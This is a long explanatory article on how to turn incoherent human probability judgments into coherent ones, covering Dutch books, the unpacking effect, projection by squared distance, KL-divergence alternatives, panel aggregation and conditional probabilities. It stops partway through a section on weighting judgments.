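# Which coherent beliefs should an AI extract from incoherent human judgments?

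## What are incoherent judgments, and why not simply copy them?

Probability judgments are incoherent when no single probability distribution could produce all of them. Someone who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70% and the chance of a dry day at 50% has made incoherent judgments, because exactly one of the two will happen, so the chances should add up to 100%. Laypeople make judgments like these, usually without noticing, and so do experts in their own field.

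The problem arises whenever someone needs one usable set of probabilities but has conflicting ones. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) mentions experts whose forecasts disagree, a person whose beliefs clash, a market maker who must quote prices, and a language model whose answers change with the wording of the prompt. An AI system that learns from people's forecasts, ratings or answers has the same problem. It can reproduce the contradictions in what people told it, or it can replace their judgments with a coherent set. This replacement is called coherentization, and the usual method picks the coherent set closest to what the person said. People's preferences also contradict one another, which raises harder questions.

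### Credences and the rules they should obey

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, written as a number from 0 to 1. A woman who is 80% sure she locked the door has a credence of 0.8 that she did. The number a person reports is a stated judgment. It may differ from their credence because people round, misread questions, or have never put the belief into numbers.

Two rules of probability matter most here. Credences in a proposition and in its negation (its complement) must sum to 1. If A and B exclude each other, the credence in "A or B" must equal the sum of the credences in A and in B. In Hess and Levine's weather example, the probability of "warm and rainy" plus the probability of "cold and rainy" must equal the probability of "rainy". A partition is a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true, such as the seven possible days for a single meeting that is certain to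 happen next week. Credences over a partition must sum to 1, however finely it divides the possibilities.

Other rules limit a credence without fixing its value. In an example from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's book *The Dutch Book Arguments*, nobody should be more confident that the seas will rise by over 2 metres in the next century than that they will rise by over 1 metre. Similarly, someone with credence 0.8 that a day will be warm and 0.7 that it will be rainy must have credence of at least 0.5 that it will be both, because otherwise their credence that it will be warm or rainy would exceed 1.

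A set of credences is coherent if a single probability distribution yields all of them. Coherent credences can still be unreasonable. For example, credences of 0.99 that a volcano will erupt tomorrow and 0.01 that it won't are coherent, but they would be absurd for most volcanoes.

*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew 2018) gives a minimal example of incoherence. Amira, an expert in the epidemiology of influenza, has credence 0.5 that the next flu pandemic will come in a certain year and credence 0.1 that it will not. Exactly one of these must be true, so her credences should sum to 1, but they sum to 0.6. Pettigrew stipulates that these are Amira's real credences, not measurement errors. A system learning from her would have only the two numbers, which might be her real credences or a mistake in reporting them.

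### The sure loss

The classic argument that the missing 0.4 should bother Amira is that a buyer could make her lose money whatever happens. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a proposition is true and nothing otherwise. On the usual assumption, if Amira's credence in the proposition is 0.5, she considers $0.50 a fair price for the ticket and is as willing to sell at that price as to buy. A buyer who knows her credences can therefore buy two tickets from her, one on the pandemic coming that year for $0.50 and one on it not coming for $0.10. Amira collects $0.60, but exactly one ticket must win, so she pays out $1.00 and loses $0.40.

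| Amira's gain or loss, in dollars | Pandemic comes that year | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on the pandemic, sold for 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Ticket against it, sold for 0.10 | +0.10 | −0.90 |
| Total | −0.40 | −0.40 |

Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the general theorem that for any betting prices that break the rules of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees one side a loss. The loss comes from the combination, since each bet is fair by the person's own credences. Conversely, prices that obey the rules never expose anyone to a sure loss from a finite set of bets. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti called prices with this immunity "coherent".

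Credences that sum to more than 1 fail the same way, with the buying and selling reversed. An older supplement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person with credence 0.51 in both a claim and its negation, who would pay 1.02 dollars for two tickets that together return exactly 1 dollar.

This proves less than it first seems to, because Amira can refuse to bet, or might never meet anyone who knows her credences and wants to exploit them. The same credences that allow a sure loss also allow a sure gain, since she would pay 0.60 and receive 1.00 if she bought both tickets at her own prices. The philosopher Alan Hájek answers this second objection by saying that people should accept bets that look better than fair as well as bets that look fair. A coherent person would then take the sure gain too, so Amira's incoherence exposes her to a sure loss without giving her any advantage.

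The argument is stronger against someone who must post prices and trade at them with an opponent who is trying to win. A market maker is close to that position, and so is software that automatically sets odds or commits money for anyone who asks. A program that had copied Amira's two credences could lose 40 cents on every pair of tickets until someone stopped it.

### The unpacking effect

Amira is invented, but several studies have found that people give an event and its complement probabilities that sum to less than 1. Other studies find that these sum to about 1, and that incoherence appears when people judge more than two possibilities. People tend to give the parts of an event more probability in total than they give the whole, which is called the unpacking effect.

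*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports two earlier experiments by Mandel in which undergraduates forecast the probability of terrorism. Their estimates for terrorism by Al Qaeda and for terrorism by people unaffiliated with it added up, on average, to 2.4 times their estimate for terrorism in general. Even if both kinds of attack might happen, the ratio could not coherently exceed 2, because neither kind can be more probable than terrorism in general.

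The standard account is support theory, proposed by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler in *Support Theory* (1994). It holds that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. A more detailed description usually gets a higher one, because it may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked or draw attention to ones they already knew about.

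Drawing attention to an outcome seems to be enough to make people judge it more likely. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a 67-year-old man admitted with a heart attack to 52 physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each for the probability of one of four outcomes. The average answers were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that. These add up to 164%, though the physicians presumably already knew that a patient might live for five years. When the same researchers split the case into only two outcomes for medical students in Toronto, the answers were 78% for surviving the hospital stay and 21% for dying in hospital, which add up to 99%. Different people judged each outcome in both experiments, so the physicians' answers were incoherent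 as a group, but no individual physician was necessarily incoherent.

Mandel and colleagues found the same thing within individuals. They gave 50 British intelligence analysts a fictional case in which a detained man belonged to one of four tribes, two friendly and two hostile. Each analyst judged the probability that he belonged to each tribe, and then to each camp, friendly or hostile. The probabilities for the two camps summed to 0.98 on average among analysts working in their own way, and to 0.95 among those using a structured technique that their service teaches. For the four tribes, the sums were 1.54 and 1.77, respectively, even though the analysts knew that the tribes made up the camps and had every figure they needed in front of them. Such excesses tend to grow with the number of parts, according to *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a more recent model of how people arrive at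 these numbers.

Wording can have a similar effect without any list of parts. "Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week" means the same as "the hottest day next week will be Sunday", but the first suggests two possibilities and the second suggests seven. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated a set of classic experiments on this with 603 Americans. For a weather question of this kind, the average probability was 32% with the first type of wording and 27% with the second. For a question about whether a job applicant would get an offer, the averages were 60% and 48%. The effects were mostly weaker than in the original experiments, and there was no clear difference for a question about share prices.

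The direction of the effect is fairly dependable, but its size depends a good deal on the question. *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) points out that even the direction can reverse, because unpacking an event into rare or hard-to-imagine examples can lower its judged probability. A learner therefore could not undo the effect by reducing the probability of every detailed description by a fixed percentage.

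### What goes wrong with copying

Copying is right for some purposes. If the task is to predict what Amira will say when she is asked again, 0.5 and 0.1 are the best guesses, and adjusting them to be coherent would make the prediction worse.

Copying incoherent credences becomes a problem when someone acts on them. Suppose a health ministry can buy a stockpile of vaccine for 75 million dollars, which would save 100 million dollars if the pandemic came that year and nothing if it did not. A system that looks up Amira's credence in the pandemic finds 0.5, calculates an expected saving of 50 million, and advises against buying. Another system looks up her credence that there will be no pandemic and finds 0.1. It infers a 0.9 chance of a pandemic, calculates an expected saving of 90 million, and advises the ministry to buy. Both systems copied Amira's credences accurately, but for any price between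 50 and 90 million dollars, the advice depends on which credence a system looks up.

Using both credences at once is no better. Suppose the ministry is offered 60 million dollars if the pandemic comes and 60 million if it does not. Weighted by Amira's credences, the offer is worth 0.5 × 60 plus 0.1 × 60, or 36 million. The program would turn it down for an unconditional 40 million and so lose 20 million for certain, as in the Dutch book, though no bookmaker is involved.

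People's decisions may also change with how a situation is described. Redelmeier and colleagues described the same patient, who had fever and headache, to 148 medical students. Half read a sentence naming five possible diagnoses, including sinusitis, and the other half read one naming only sinusitis. In the first group, 32% recommended a CAT scan of the head, compared with 20% in the second. However, Ding and Feldman could not reproduce an older finding that wording changes which of two bets people choose. In their study, 21% took the risky bet under one wording and 24% under the other. The evidence about people's own choices is therefore mixed, but the ministry's program goes wrong either way because it calculates its advice from whichever number it reads.

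*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4's probabilities for logically related events break the rules of probability in ways that resemble people's errors. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that a newer model's probabilities for an event and its complement had a sum much closer to 1 than its probabilities for three possibilities did. The resemblance does not establish that the models learned these errors from human writing, but the errors do mean that a developer cannot count on a model becoming coherent on its own.

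### Three things a repair might be for

If we can't simply copy the two numbers, we have to change them, and how we should change them depends on what we want them for. Pettigrew opens with three uses for a coherent version of expert opinion. We might set our own credences by it, publish it in a World Health Organization report as the experts' view, or use it to decide how to spend research money. For the first use, we need accuracy, meaning credences as close as possible to the truth. For the second, we need fidelity, meaning the output should still represent what Amira believes. For the third, we need numbers we can base decisions on, which lead to the same decision however we phrase the question.

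Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, draws part of this distinction when he separates the role of credences in representing the world from their role in guiding action. One repair sometimes serves every purpose, but the aims can conflict.

In Amira's case, an accurate forecast could easily be unfaithful to her beliefs. Flu pandemics arrive a few times in a century, so a system designed only for accuracy would probably give the pandemic a probability much lower than 0.5 for any particular year, unless Amira knew something special. That may be an excellent forecast, but the World Health Organization could not honestly publish it as Amira's view.

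The most faithful summary of someone's judgments is also not always the most useful one for making decisions. The most faithful summary of Amira's may be that she gives the pandemic a probability somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9. That is enough for a reader of a report, but the ministry needs a narrower estimate because the result of its calculation changes within that range.

Accuracy is also different from coherence. Zhu and colleagues propose a model in which people estimate a probability from a few remembered or imagined cases, then move the estimate towards the middle because the sample is so small. This adjustment makes the individual estimates more accurate on average but inconsistent with one another. If people do estimate this way, some of their incoherence is a by-product of sensible caution, and a repair that ignored the caution could lose some of that accuracy.

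Deciding that the judgments should be coherent also doesn't determine what the numbers should be. One standard repair method changes Amira's 0.5 to 0.7, and another changes it to 0.83. At a price of 75 million, the ministry would buy the vaccine if it used 0.83 but not if it used 0.7.

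## How is the nearest coherent set of beliefs found?

The standard repair makes a person's judgments coherent while changing them as little as possible. Amira's credences of 0.5 and 0.1 fall 0.4 short of 1, so the repair raises each by 0.2, to 0.7 and 0.3. Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi proposed the general method in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance* (2006) and called it the coherent approximation principle. Pettigrew, in *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017), calls the idea behind it "minimal mutilation". Osherson, Lane and colleagues presented an early version in *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment* (2001). They asked college students for the chances of various weather events. None of the students answered coherently, but a computer could find coherent probabilities close to each student's answers.

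### The calculation

Suppose someone says that tomorrow has a 0.8 chance of being warm, a 0.7 chance of being rainy, and a 0.35 chance of being both. The first step is to list the possible worlds, meaning every combination of true and false that the judged propositions can have. These three propositions, which Hess and Levine also use, allow four worlds. In each world, a proposition gets 1 if true and 0 if false.

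| World | Warm | Rainy | Warm and rainy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, rainy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Warm, dry | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cold, rainy | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cold, dry | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second step is to form the set of all coherent credences. Someone certain of one world would give the numbers in that world's row. Someone unsure would give an average of the rows, weighted by how probable they think each world is. For example, a person who thinks the four worlds equally likely has credences of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. The coherent sets of credences are exactly these weighted averages.

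The third step is to find the average with the smallest squared distance from the stated judgments, called the projection. The squared distance is the sum of the squared differences. For example, if the credences for "warm" and "rainy" are 0.8 and 0.7, the credence for "warm and rainy" must be at least 0.5, so a stated 0.35 is 0.15 too low. The projection spreads the correction evenly over the three judgments, which become 0.75, 0.65 and 0.40, because one large change adds more to the squared distance than several small ones with the same total.

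The arithmetic is simpler for a partition. Suppose an intelligence analyst gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to the four tribes that a detained man might belong to. They sum to 1.2, so the projection subtracts 0.05 from each and returns 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25. The squared distance from the analyst's numbers is 4 × 0.05², or 0.01, so the straight-line distance is 0.10. Many people would instead divide each number by 1.2, which keeps the ratios between them. That gives about 0.17, 0.25, 0.33 and 0.25, which is slightly further from the analyst's numbers, at 0.103.

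### When a small chance becomes zero

Subtracting the same amount from every judgment reduces the small ones by the largest proportion. Suppose a doctor gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.05 to three diagnoses, exactly one of which is right. The total is 0.25 too high, but subtracting a third of that from each would make the last probability negative. The projection instead sets the last probability to zero and subtracts the remaining excess equally from the other two, 0.1 from each, which gives 0.8, 0.2 and 0.

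The doctor gave the third diagnosis a 5% chance, but the repaired version gives it a probability of zero. A program using the repaired numbers would assign no value to testing for it. Even if other evidence for the diagnosis turned up, updating by Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, would leave its probability at zero, because the formula multiplies the old probability.

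In a partition, projection by squared distance turns a positive credence into zero only when the judgments sum to more than 1, since otherwise it raises them all. But the unpacking effect tends to make people's judgments of long lists sum to more than 1. Projecting the Tel Aviv physicians' average answers would lower the probability that their heart attack patient dies in hospital from 14% to zero. Some other measures of distance never turn a positive credence into zero. A developer who prefers squared distance could set a minimum credence, such as 0.01, but would have to choose that number by hand.

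### Why there is only one nearest answer

For Amira's two credences, the coherent set is a line segment from certainty that the pandemic will come to certainty that it will not. For the three weather judgments, it is a tetrahedron, a solid with four triangular faces, whose corners are the four worlds in the table. In general, it is a polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents, with a possible world at each corner.

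Each face corresponds to a rule that coherent credences must obey. The four faces of the weather tetrahedron give these rules:

- "Warm and rainy" cannot have a negative probability.
- It cannot be more probable than "warm".
- It cannot be more probable than "rainy".
- The probabilities of "warm" and "rainy" cannot add up to more than 1 plus the probability of both.

Hess and Levine prove that the faces give the shortest complete list of rules a bookmaker must check to avoid a Dutch book. Incoherent judgments break at least one of these rules, and the broken rule shows which bets lose money. The original weather judgments break the fourth rule. At those prices, the person would buy tickets on "warm" and "rainy" for a total of $1.50 and sell one on "warm and rainy" for $0.35. They would spend $1.15 overall and get back at most $1, so they would lose at least 15 cents.

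This shape also guarantees a single nearest answer. Suppose two coherent sets of credences tied for nearest to the stated judgments. The point halfway between them would also be coherent, because the shape has no dents, and it would be closer than either, so neither would be the nearest. Hess and Levine prove a general version for any distance that adds up a separate penalty for each judgment. Each penalty must be zero only when the judgment stays the same, must be strictly convex (at a halfway point, it is less than the average of the penalties at the two ends), and must meet a mild continuity condition. At least one coherent set must also be a finite distance away. Squared distance always meets these conditions. A distance that sets an infinite penalty for changing a stated 0 or 1 can put every coherent set infinitely far away, for example when someone is certain both that it will rain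 and that it won't.

Adding up the sizes of the changes without squaring them fails the convexity condition. Amira's credences need to rise by 0.4 in total, and every way of dividing that increase gives the same sum, so her credence in a pandemic could end up anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. *Efficient L1-based probability assessments correction* (Baioletti and Capotorti, 2015) accepts this and lets the repair return a range.

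A unique answer isn't necessarily correct. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues point out in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* that minimizing squared distance finds a person's most likely underlying credences if those credences are coherent and the person reports them with random errors of the same typical size. The unpacking effect doesn't fit the assumption of random errors well, because it mostly raises judgments of detailed possibilities.

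### Repairing a panel's judgments

The same calculation can combine judgments from several people, which was Osherson and Vardi's original purpose. If all the judges are coherent and judge the same events, the projection is the average of their judgments. When people skip questions, the averages can be incoherent even if each person is coherent. In an example from Predd and colleagues, Alice gives one event a probability of 0.75 and a second event 0.20. Bob gives the first event 0.60 and gives 0.40 to both happening. Chris gives 0 to the second event and to both happening. The averages are 0.675 for the first event, 0.10 for the second, and 0.20 for both, which is incoherent because two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is alone. Projection leaves the first average unchanged and moves the other two to 0.15.

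This lets experts answer only the questions they feel able to answer, an advantage that *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* emphasises. The drawback is that the panel's output may be a number that nobody gave, such as the 0.15 here.

### Too many worlds to list

Three weather judgments need only four worlds, but the number can grow quickly. If *n* propositions are logically independent, each can be true or false whatever the others are, so there are 2ⁿ worlds. Ten propositions give 1,024 worlds, and thirty give more than a billion. Thirty is a realistic number. In one data set that Osherson and Vardi used, 47 business students forecast events built from 30 basic propositions about ten stocks.

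Not every list grows this way, since a partition of *n* possibilities has only *n* worlds. But the general problem is NP-hard. A program that could always find the projection could also work out whether any set of logical statements can all be true together, and no known algorithm is guaranteed to do that quickly. Osherson and Vardi used a randomised search instead, which took hours for a reasonably large panel.

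Predd and colleagues found a faster method that relies on the fact that people usually judge simple events. It puts related judgments into small groups, such as a proposition and its negation, or two propositions and their conjunction ("both are true"). It replaces the judgments in one group with the nearest set that is coherent within that group, then does the same for the next group, using the updated numbers. After the last group, it starts again from the first. Because the groups overlap, a correction in one leads to corrections in others, and the numbers gradually stop changing.

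In the five data sets that Predd and colleagues tried, the numbers settled within ten rounds. Adjusting the 1,598 stock forecasts took about ten seconds on a 1 GHz computer. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* later applied a related method to nearly half a million estimates that roughly 16,000 people made about the 2008 US presidential election. This method gives more weight to judges who seem more credible.

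The faster method gives up the guarantee of coherence across all the judgments. Suppose someone gives each of three stocks a 0.5 chance of beating the market and gives every pair of them a 0 chance of both doing so. Each pair passes the check, because 0.5 + 0.5 − 0 is not more than 1, so the program changes nothing. But if no two of the stocks can beat the market together, their three chances cannot add up to more than 1, and here they add up to 1.5. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if its stock, or both stocks in its pair, beat the market. At these prices, the person could buy a ticket on each stock for $1.50 in total and sell a ticket on each pair for nothing. They would get back at most $1 and lose at least 50 cents. A check on all three stocks at once would find the error, but larger groups make each step slower.

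The result also may not be the nearest coherent set of beliefs. Repeated projection is certain to reach the nearest point only when each group's coherent set is flat and has no edges, like an endless plane. Rules such as "no credence below zero" create edges, so the program may stop at beliefs that satisfy every group but are further from the stated judgments than necessary. A variant called Dykstra's algorithm fixes this by keeping track of earlier corrections, but it still can't find contradictions that no group covers.

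Both losses seem to have been small for the stock forecasts. When Predd and colleagues repaired each student's judgments separately, the average Brier score, a penalty based on squared errors, was 0.273, compared with 0.272 for the exact calculation. Because this comparison covers one student at a time, it is weaker evidence about the panel as a whole.

### Conditional probabilities

The argument for a single nearest answer requires every point halfway between two coherent sets of beliefs to be coherent. Conditional probabilities break that requirement. For example, the probability that a patient has an infection, multiplied by the probability that they have a fever if they are infected, must equal the probability that they have both. If the first two probabilities are both 0.8, the third must be 0.64. If they are both 0.2, it must be 0.04. The point halfway between these two coherent sets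 is 0.5, 0.5 and 0.34, which is incoherent because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. Capotorti and Vantaggi use a rule of the same form in *Incoherence correction strategies in statistical matching* (2011) to show that the set of all coherent beliefs is curved when conditional probabilities are included, and warn that this can make the usual distances hard to minimise.

Squared distance can also produce ties. Suppose a clinic's records show that 4% of patients have both the infection and a fever. A doctor says that half of the patients have the infection and that half of those with the infection have a fever, which would imply 25%. If we keep the 4% fixed and change only the doctor's judgments, two answers tie for closest. In one, 40% of patients have the infection and 10% of those have a fever. In the other, 10% have the infection and 40% of those have a fever. These would lead to very different plans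 for the clinic.

Capotorti, Regoli and Vattari (2009), in *On the use of a new discrepancy measure to correct incoherent assessments*, avoid much of this trouble by using a different distance and searching over the probabilities of the worlds. Write pᵢ for the stated probability of an event under some condition. A candidate distribution over the worlds gives the condition a probability wᵢ and the event, under that condition, a probability qᵢ. The distance, which they call the discrepancy, is

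Σ wᵢ [ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) + (1 − qᵢ) ln((1 − qᵢ)/(1 − pᵢ)) ].

The bracketed part is zero when the repaired judgment equals the stated one, and it grows as they move apart. The weight wᵢ makes a judgment matter less when its condition is unlikely, because a forecast about infected patients is neither right nor wrong about a patient who isn't infected.

The set of distributions over the worlds is convex even when the set of conditional probabilities isn't, and the discrepancy is a convex function of the distribution. A minimum therefore always exists. If it gives every condition a positive probability, the repaired judgments are unique. In the clinic example, at the only minimum, 36% of patients are infected and 11% of infected patients have a fever. This is close to the first of the two tied answers, because the discrepancy weights a large change to the fever judgment by the share of patients who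 are infected.

If the best distribution gives a condition zero probability, the judgments under that condition drop out of the sum, and the program has to repair them in a further round. Judgments of exactly 0 or 1 also need separate treatment, because the formula's logarithms break down at those values. The list of worlds may still be long enough to cause memory problems. *A further step for efficient corrections of inconsistent probabilistic data sets* (Baioletti and Capotorti, 2023) describes a method whose memory use grows much more slowly than the number of worlds.

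In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) kept squared distance and used a general-purpose program for nonlinear problems. Their data came from 2,858 people who judged probabilities about two species of turtle on a fictional island that differ only in how often they carry certain genes. Participants received some of the probabilities and estimated others that were linked to them by Bayes' theorem. Collins and colleagues repaired the conditional and unconditional judgments separately to keep the calculation manageable, and ignored violations smaller than 0.01 because participants could enter only rounded numbers. They knew of no earlier use of the coherent approximation principle on conditional judgments of this kind, although Capotorti and colleagues had already been repairing conditional judgments with their own distance. Collins and colleagues cite a proof that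 the answer is unique, but it covers only rules that add and subtract, so it does not extend to the conditional judgments.

A developer who can choose the questions may be able to avoid the problem. If the doctor estimates the share of patients with the infection and the share with both the infection and a fever, the only rule linking the two is that the second can't exceed the first. The coherent set then has flat faces again, and the program can calculate the conditional probability after the repair.

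## How much does the answer depend on the measure of distance?

Projection by squared distance raises Amira's credence in a pandemic from 0.5 to 0.70. Other standard measures of distance raise it to 0.75 or 0.83. Whether the ministry buys the vaccine can depend on which measure is used, since at a price of 75 million dollars the purchase breaks even at a credence of 0.75.

### Four measures

Write *s* for a stated credence and *r* for its repaired value. The four measures add up these penalties, one for each judgment:

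- Squared distance: (r − s)²
- Generalized Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: r ln(r/s) − r + s
- Binary KL divergence: r ln(r/s) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − s))
- Transposed binary KL divergence: s ln(s/r) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − r))

KL divergence comes from information theory. Its binary version is the expected extra surprise from holding credence *s* when the true probability is *r*. Capotorti and colleagues' distance for conditional judgments is a weighted form of this binary version. The transposed version swaps *r* and *s*.

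On a partition, the repaired credences must sum to 1, so raising one means lowering another. At the nearest point, no such trade reduces the total penalty, which means that a tiny further change must cost the same for every credence. That cost tells us what each repair does:

- For squared distance, it is proportional to r − s, so the repair adds the same amount to every credence, except any that it sets to zero.
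- For generalized KL, it is ln(r/s), so the repair multiplies every credence by the same number.
- For binary KL, it is the change in log-odds. The odds of a proposition are its probability divided by the probability of its negation, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. The repair shifts all the log-odds equally, which multiplies all the odds by the same number.
- For transposed binary KL, it is (r − s)/(r(1 − r)), so credences that end up near 0.5 change most and those near 0 or 1 change least.

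Amira's credences of 0.5 that there will be a pandemic and 0.1 that there won't give odds of 1 and 1/9. Coherent odds for and against must multiply to 1. The binary KL repair scales both odds by the same factor, so it multiplies each by 3, giving 3 and 1/3.

| Measure | Calculation | Repaired credence in the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 0.5 + (1 − 0.6)/2 | 0.70 |
| Binary KL | odds 1 × 3 = 3, and 3/(1 + 3) | 0.75 |
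| Generalized KL | 0.5/0.6 | 0.83 |
| Transposed binary KL | r(1 − r) is equal for both credences, so add 0.2 to each | 0.70 |

Generalized KL, unlike the other three measures, can return a different repair when a question is reworded. Giving "no pandemic" a credence of 0.1 should mean the same as giving "pandemic" 0.9, and the other measures return the same repair either way because they treat a proposition and its negation symmetrically. Generalized KL repairs Amira's credences of 0.5 in "pandemic" and 0.1 in "no pandemic" to 0.83 in "pandemic". If she had instead answered 0.5 and then 0.9 to two questions about "pandemic", it would return √(0.5 × 0.9), or 0.67. A system that collects answers to differently worded questions should not use a measure that reverses the ministry's decision because of the wording.

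### Credences near 0 and 1

Squared distance penalizes raising a credence from 0.50 to 0.51 as much as raising one from 0.01 to 0.02. Binary KL penalizes the second change about 20 times as much as the first, so it tends to preserve extreme credences and adjust moderate ones instead.

Hess and Levine give an example in which the stated credences over a partition are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.99. Binary KL reduces the 0.99 to 0.89, the transposed version to 0.66, squared distance to about 0.70, and generalized KL to 0.59. Whether 0.89 is sensible depends on what the person meant by 0.99. If they had strong evidence for it, their other answers should change more. If they use 0.99 loosely for "very likely", binary KL gives that one careless number too much weight.

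The choice of measure also depends on the decisions the credences will guide. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) links squared error to a decision maker who expects the thresholds for future decisions to be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The ministry's threshold is the price of the vaccine divided by what it would save, so squared distance suits a ministry that might face any price. A regulator who withdraws drugs when the risk of a fatal side effect passes 1% has more reason to use a KL measure, because the difference between 0.5% and 1.5% matters more to them than that between 50% and 51%.

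The choice of measure makes little difference when the judgments are nearly coherent. If Amira had said 0.68 and 0.28, all four repairs would give the pandemic a probability between 0.70 and 0.71. The unpacking effect often produces much larger contradictions, so a developer can't rely on the measures agreeing.

Even when the repaired numbers differ, the most likely option may stay the same. Hess and Levine tried to guess a missing letter in common five-letter English words by combining two sets of probabilities, one based on the two letters before the gap and the other on the two after it. For EM_IL, E had a probability of 0.39 based on the letters before the gap and 0.02 based on the letters after it. Binary KL combined these into about 0.14, and the transposed version into 0.20. Across all the words, though, binary KL ranked the correct letter first about 34% of the time and the transposed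 version about 33%. A developer who needs only the top answer may be able to ignore the difference, but the ministry can't, because it multiplies the probability by a sum of money.

### Measuring from coherence or to it

Squared distance is the same in both directions, but KL divergence depends on the direction. Binary KL measures from the coherent credences to the stated ones, and its transpose measures in the opposite direction.

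The first three measures in the list belong to a family called additive Bregman divergences, which Pettigrew studies. To build one, choose a strictly convex curve φ and draw its tangent at the stated credence. The penalty is the gap between the curve and the tangent at the repaired credence:

φ(r) − φ(s) − φ′(s)(r − s).

The curve x² gives squared distance, x ln x − x gives generalized KL, and x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x) gives binary KL. Squared distance and its multiples are the only symmetric members of the family. On a partition, generalized KL gives the same answer in either direction, because both versions divide each probability by the total.

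The direction of the KL divergence matters most when someone states a credence of exactly 0 or 1. Suppose Amira had said 0.5 for a pandemic and 0 for no pandemic. Binary KL puts an infinite penalty on changing a stated 0 or 1, so the repair would make her certain of a pandemic. The transposed version would give 0.75, and it puts an infinite penalty on moving any other credence to 0 or 1. If people sometimes type 0 to mean "very unlikely", the transposed version is safer.

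Hess and Levine also give a statistical reason for the transposed version. Suppose each stated credence is the fraction of independent cases in which an event happened. The coherent probabilities that make those observations most likely are those that minimize the transposed binary KL, with each penalty multiplied by the number of cases.

Suppose Amira's numbers came from computer simulations of flu seasons. In one batch of 10 seasons, 5 had a pandemic. In a separate batch of 10, 1 had no pandemic, so 9 had one. Altogether, 14 of the 20 seasons had a pandemic, which gives an estimate of 0.70. If the second batch had 30 seasons and 27 of them had a pandemic, the estimate would be 32 out of 40, or 0.80.

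Squared distance has a similar justification if the errors in all the judgments have the same typical size. For shares of independent cases, however, the typical error depends on the true probability. With 10 cases, it is about 0.16 for a true probability of 0.5 and 0.07 for a true probability of 0.05. The transposed version accounts for this.

Neither assumption fits one person's answers very well, because the same memories and habits affect all of them. Hess and Levine recommend the transposed version for combining independent sources, and ordinary binary KL for someone who is correcting their own forecasts and expects to be graded by a logarithmic scoring rule. That advice gives Amira 0.75 if she is repairing her own beliefs and 0.70 if her two numbers are separate pieces of evidence. The second reason depends on accuracy. *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (De Bona and Staffel,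 2017) shows that some ways of reducing incoherence are guaranteed to improve accuracy, provided the distance suits the measure of accuracy.

### How the questions act as weights

Suppose an interviewer asks Amira about "no pandemic" three times, in slightly different words, and she answers 0.1 each time. She has added no information, but the penalty for changing that answer now counts three times. The squared-distance repair minimizes

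(r − 0.5)² + 3(r − 0.9)²,

where *r* is her repaired credence in a pandemic. The result is the average of 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, which is 0.80 instead of 0.70. The ministry would now buy the vaccine because the interviewer repeated a question.

Changing the measure doesn't solve this. With the repeated question, the transposed binary KL also gives 0.80, binary KL gives 0.84, and generalized KL gives 0.88.

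A question can be redundant without being a duplicate, so deleting duplicates isn't enough either. If a meteorologist gives clouds a 70% chance, we can infer a 30% chance of a clear sky. Hess and Levine argue that a method for combining experts should give the same result whether or not the meteorologist also states the 30%. They call this property content invariance, and a method that adds up penalties for the stated credences lacks it.

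The effect can be large. In another of their examples, exactly one of the outcomes A, B, C and D will happen. One expert assigns 0.5 to "A or B" and 0.9 to "A, B or C", which implies 0.4 for C. A second expert assigns 0.3 to "A or B", 0.2 to "B or C", and 0.6 to D. Combining only the stated numbers by binary KL yields 0.25 for "B or C" and a probability of 0 for B. Also including everything that each expert's numbers imply raises "B or C" to 0.46, largely because the first expert's implied 0.4 for C now counts.

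Their solution is to list the events whose probabilities follow from an expert's answers, average the penalty over that list, and give every expert the same total weight. This works only if each expert is coherent. Amira's 0.5 for a pandemic implies 0.5 for no pandemic, but she also said 0.1, so her answers don't imply a single number. For people like her, a developer has to choose a standard set of questions in advance and accept that the choice affects the answer.

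Language models have a related problem. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2025) proposes projecting a model onto the set of models that answer equivalent prompts identically, weighting each prompt by how often people use it. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.5 under one wording and 0.9 under another. With squared distance, the projection changes both to 0.54 if nine in ten users choose the first wording, or to 0.86 if nine in ten choose the second. This weighting is reasonable if the aim is to change the model's typical answer as little as possible, but the popularity of a wording is not evidence that it gets better answers.

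### Choosing weights deliberately

A developer can also multiply the penalties by weights chosen for a reason. If Amira's credence in a pandemic has weight *w* and her credence in no pandemic has weight *v*, the squared-distance repair gives the pandemic

(0.5w + 0.9v)/(w + v).

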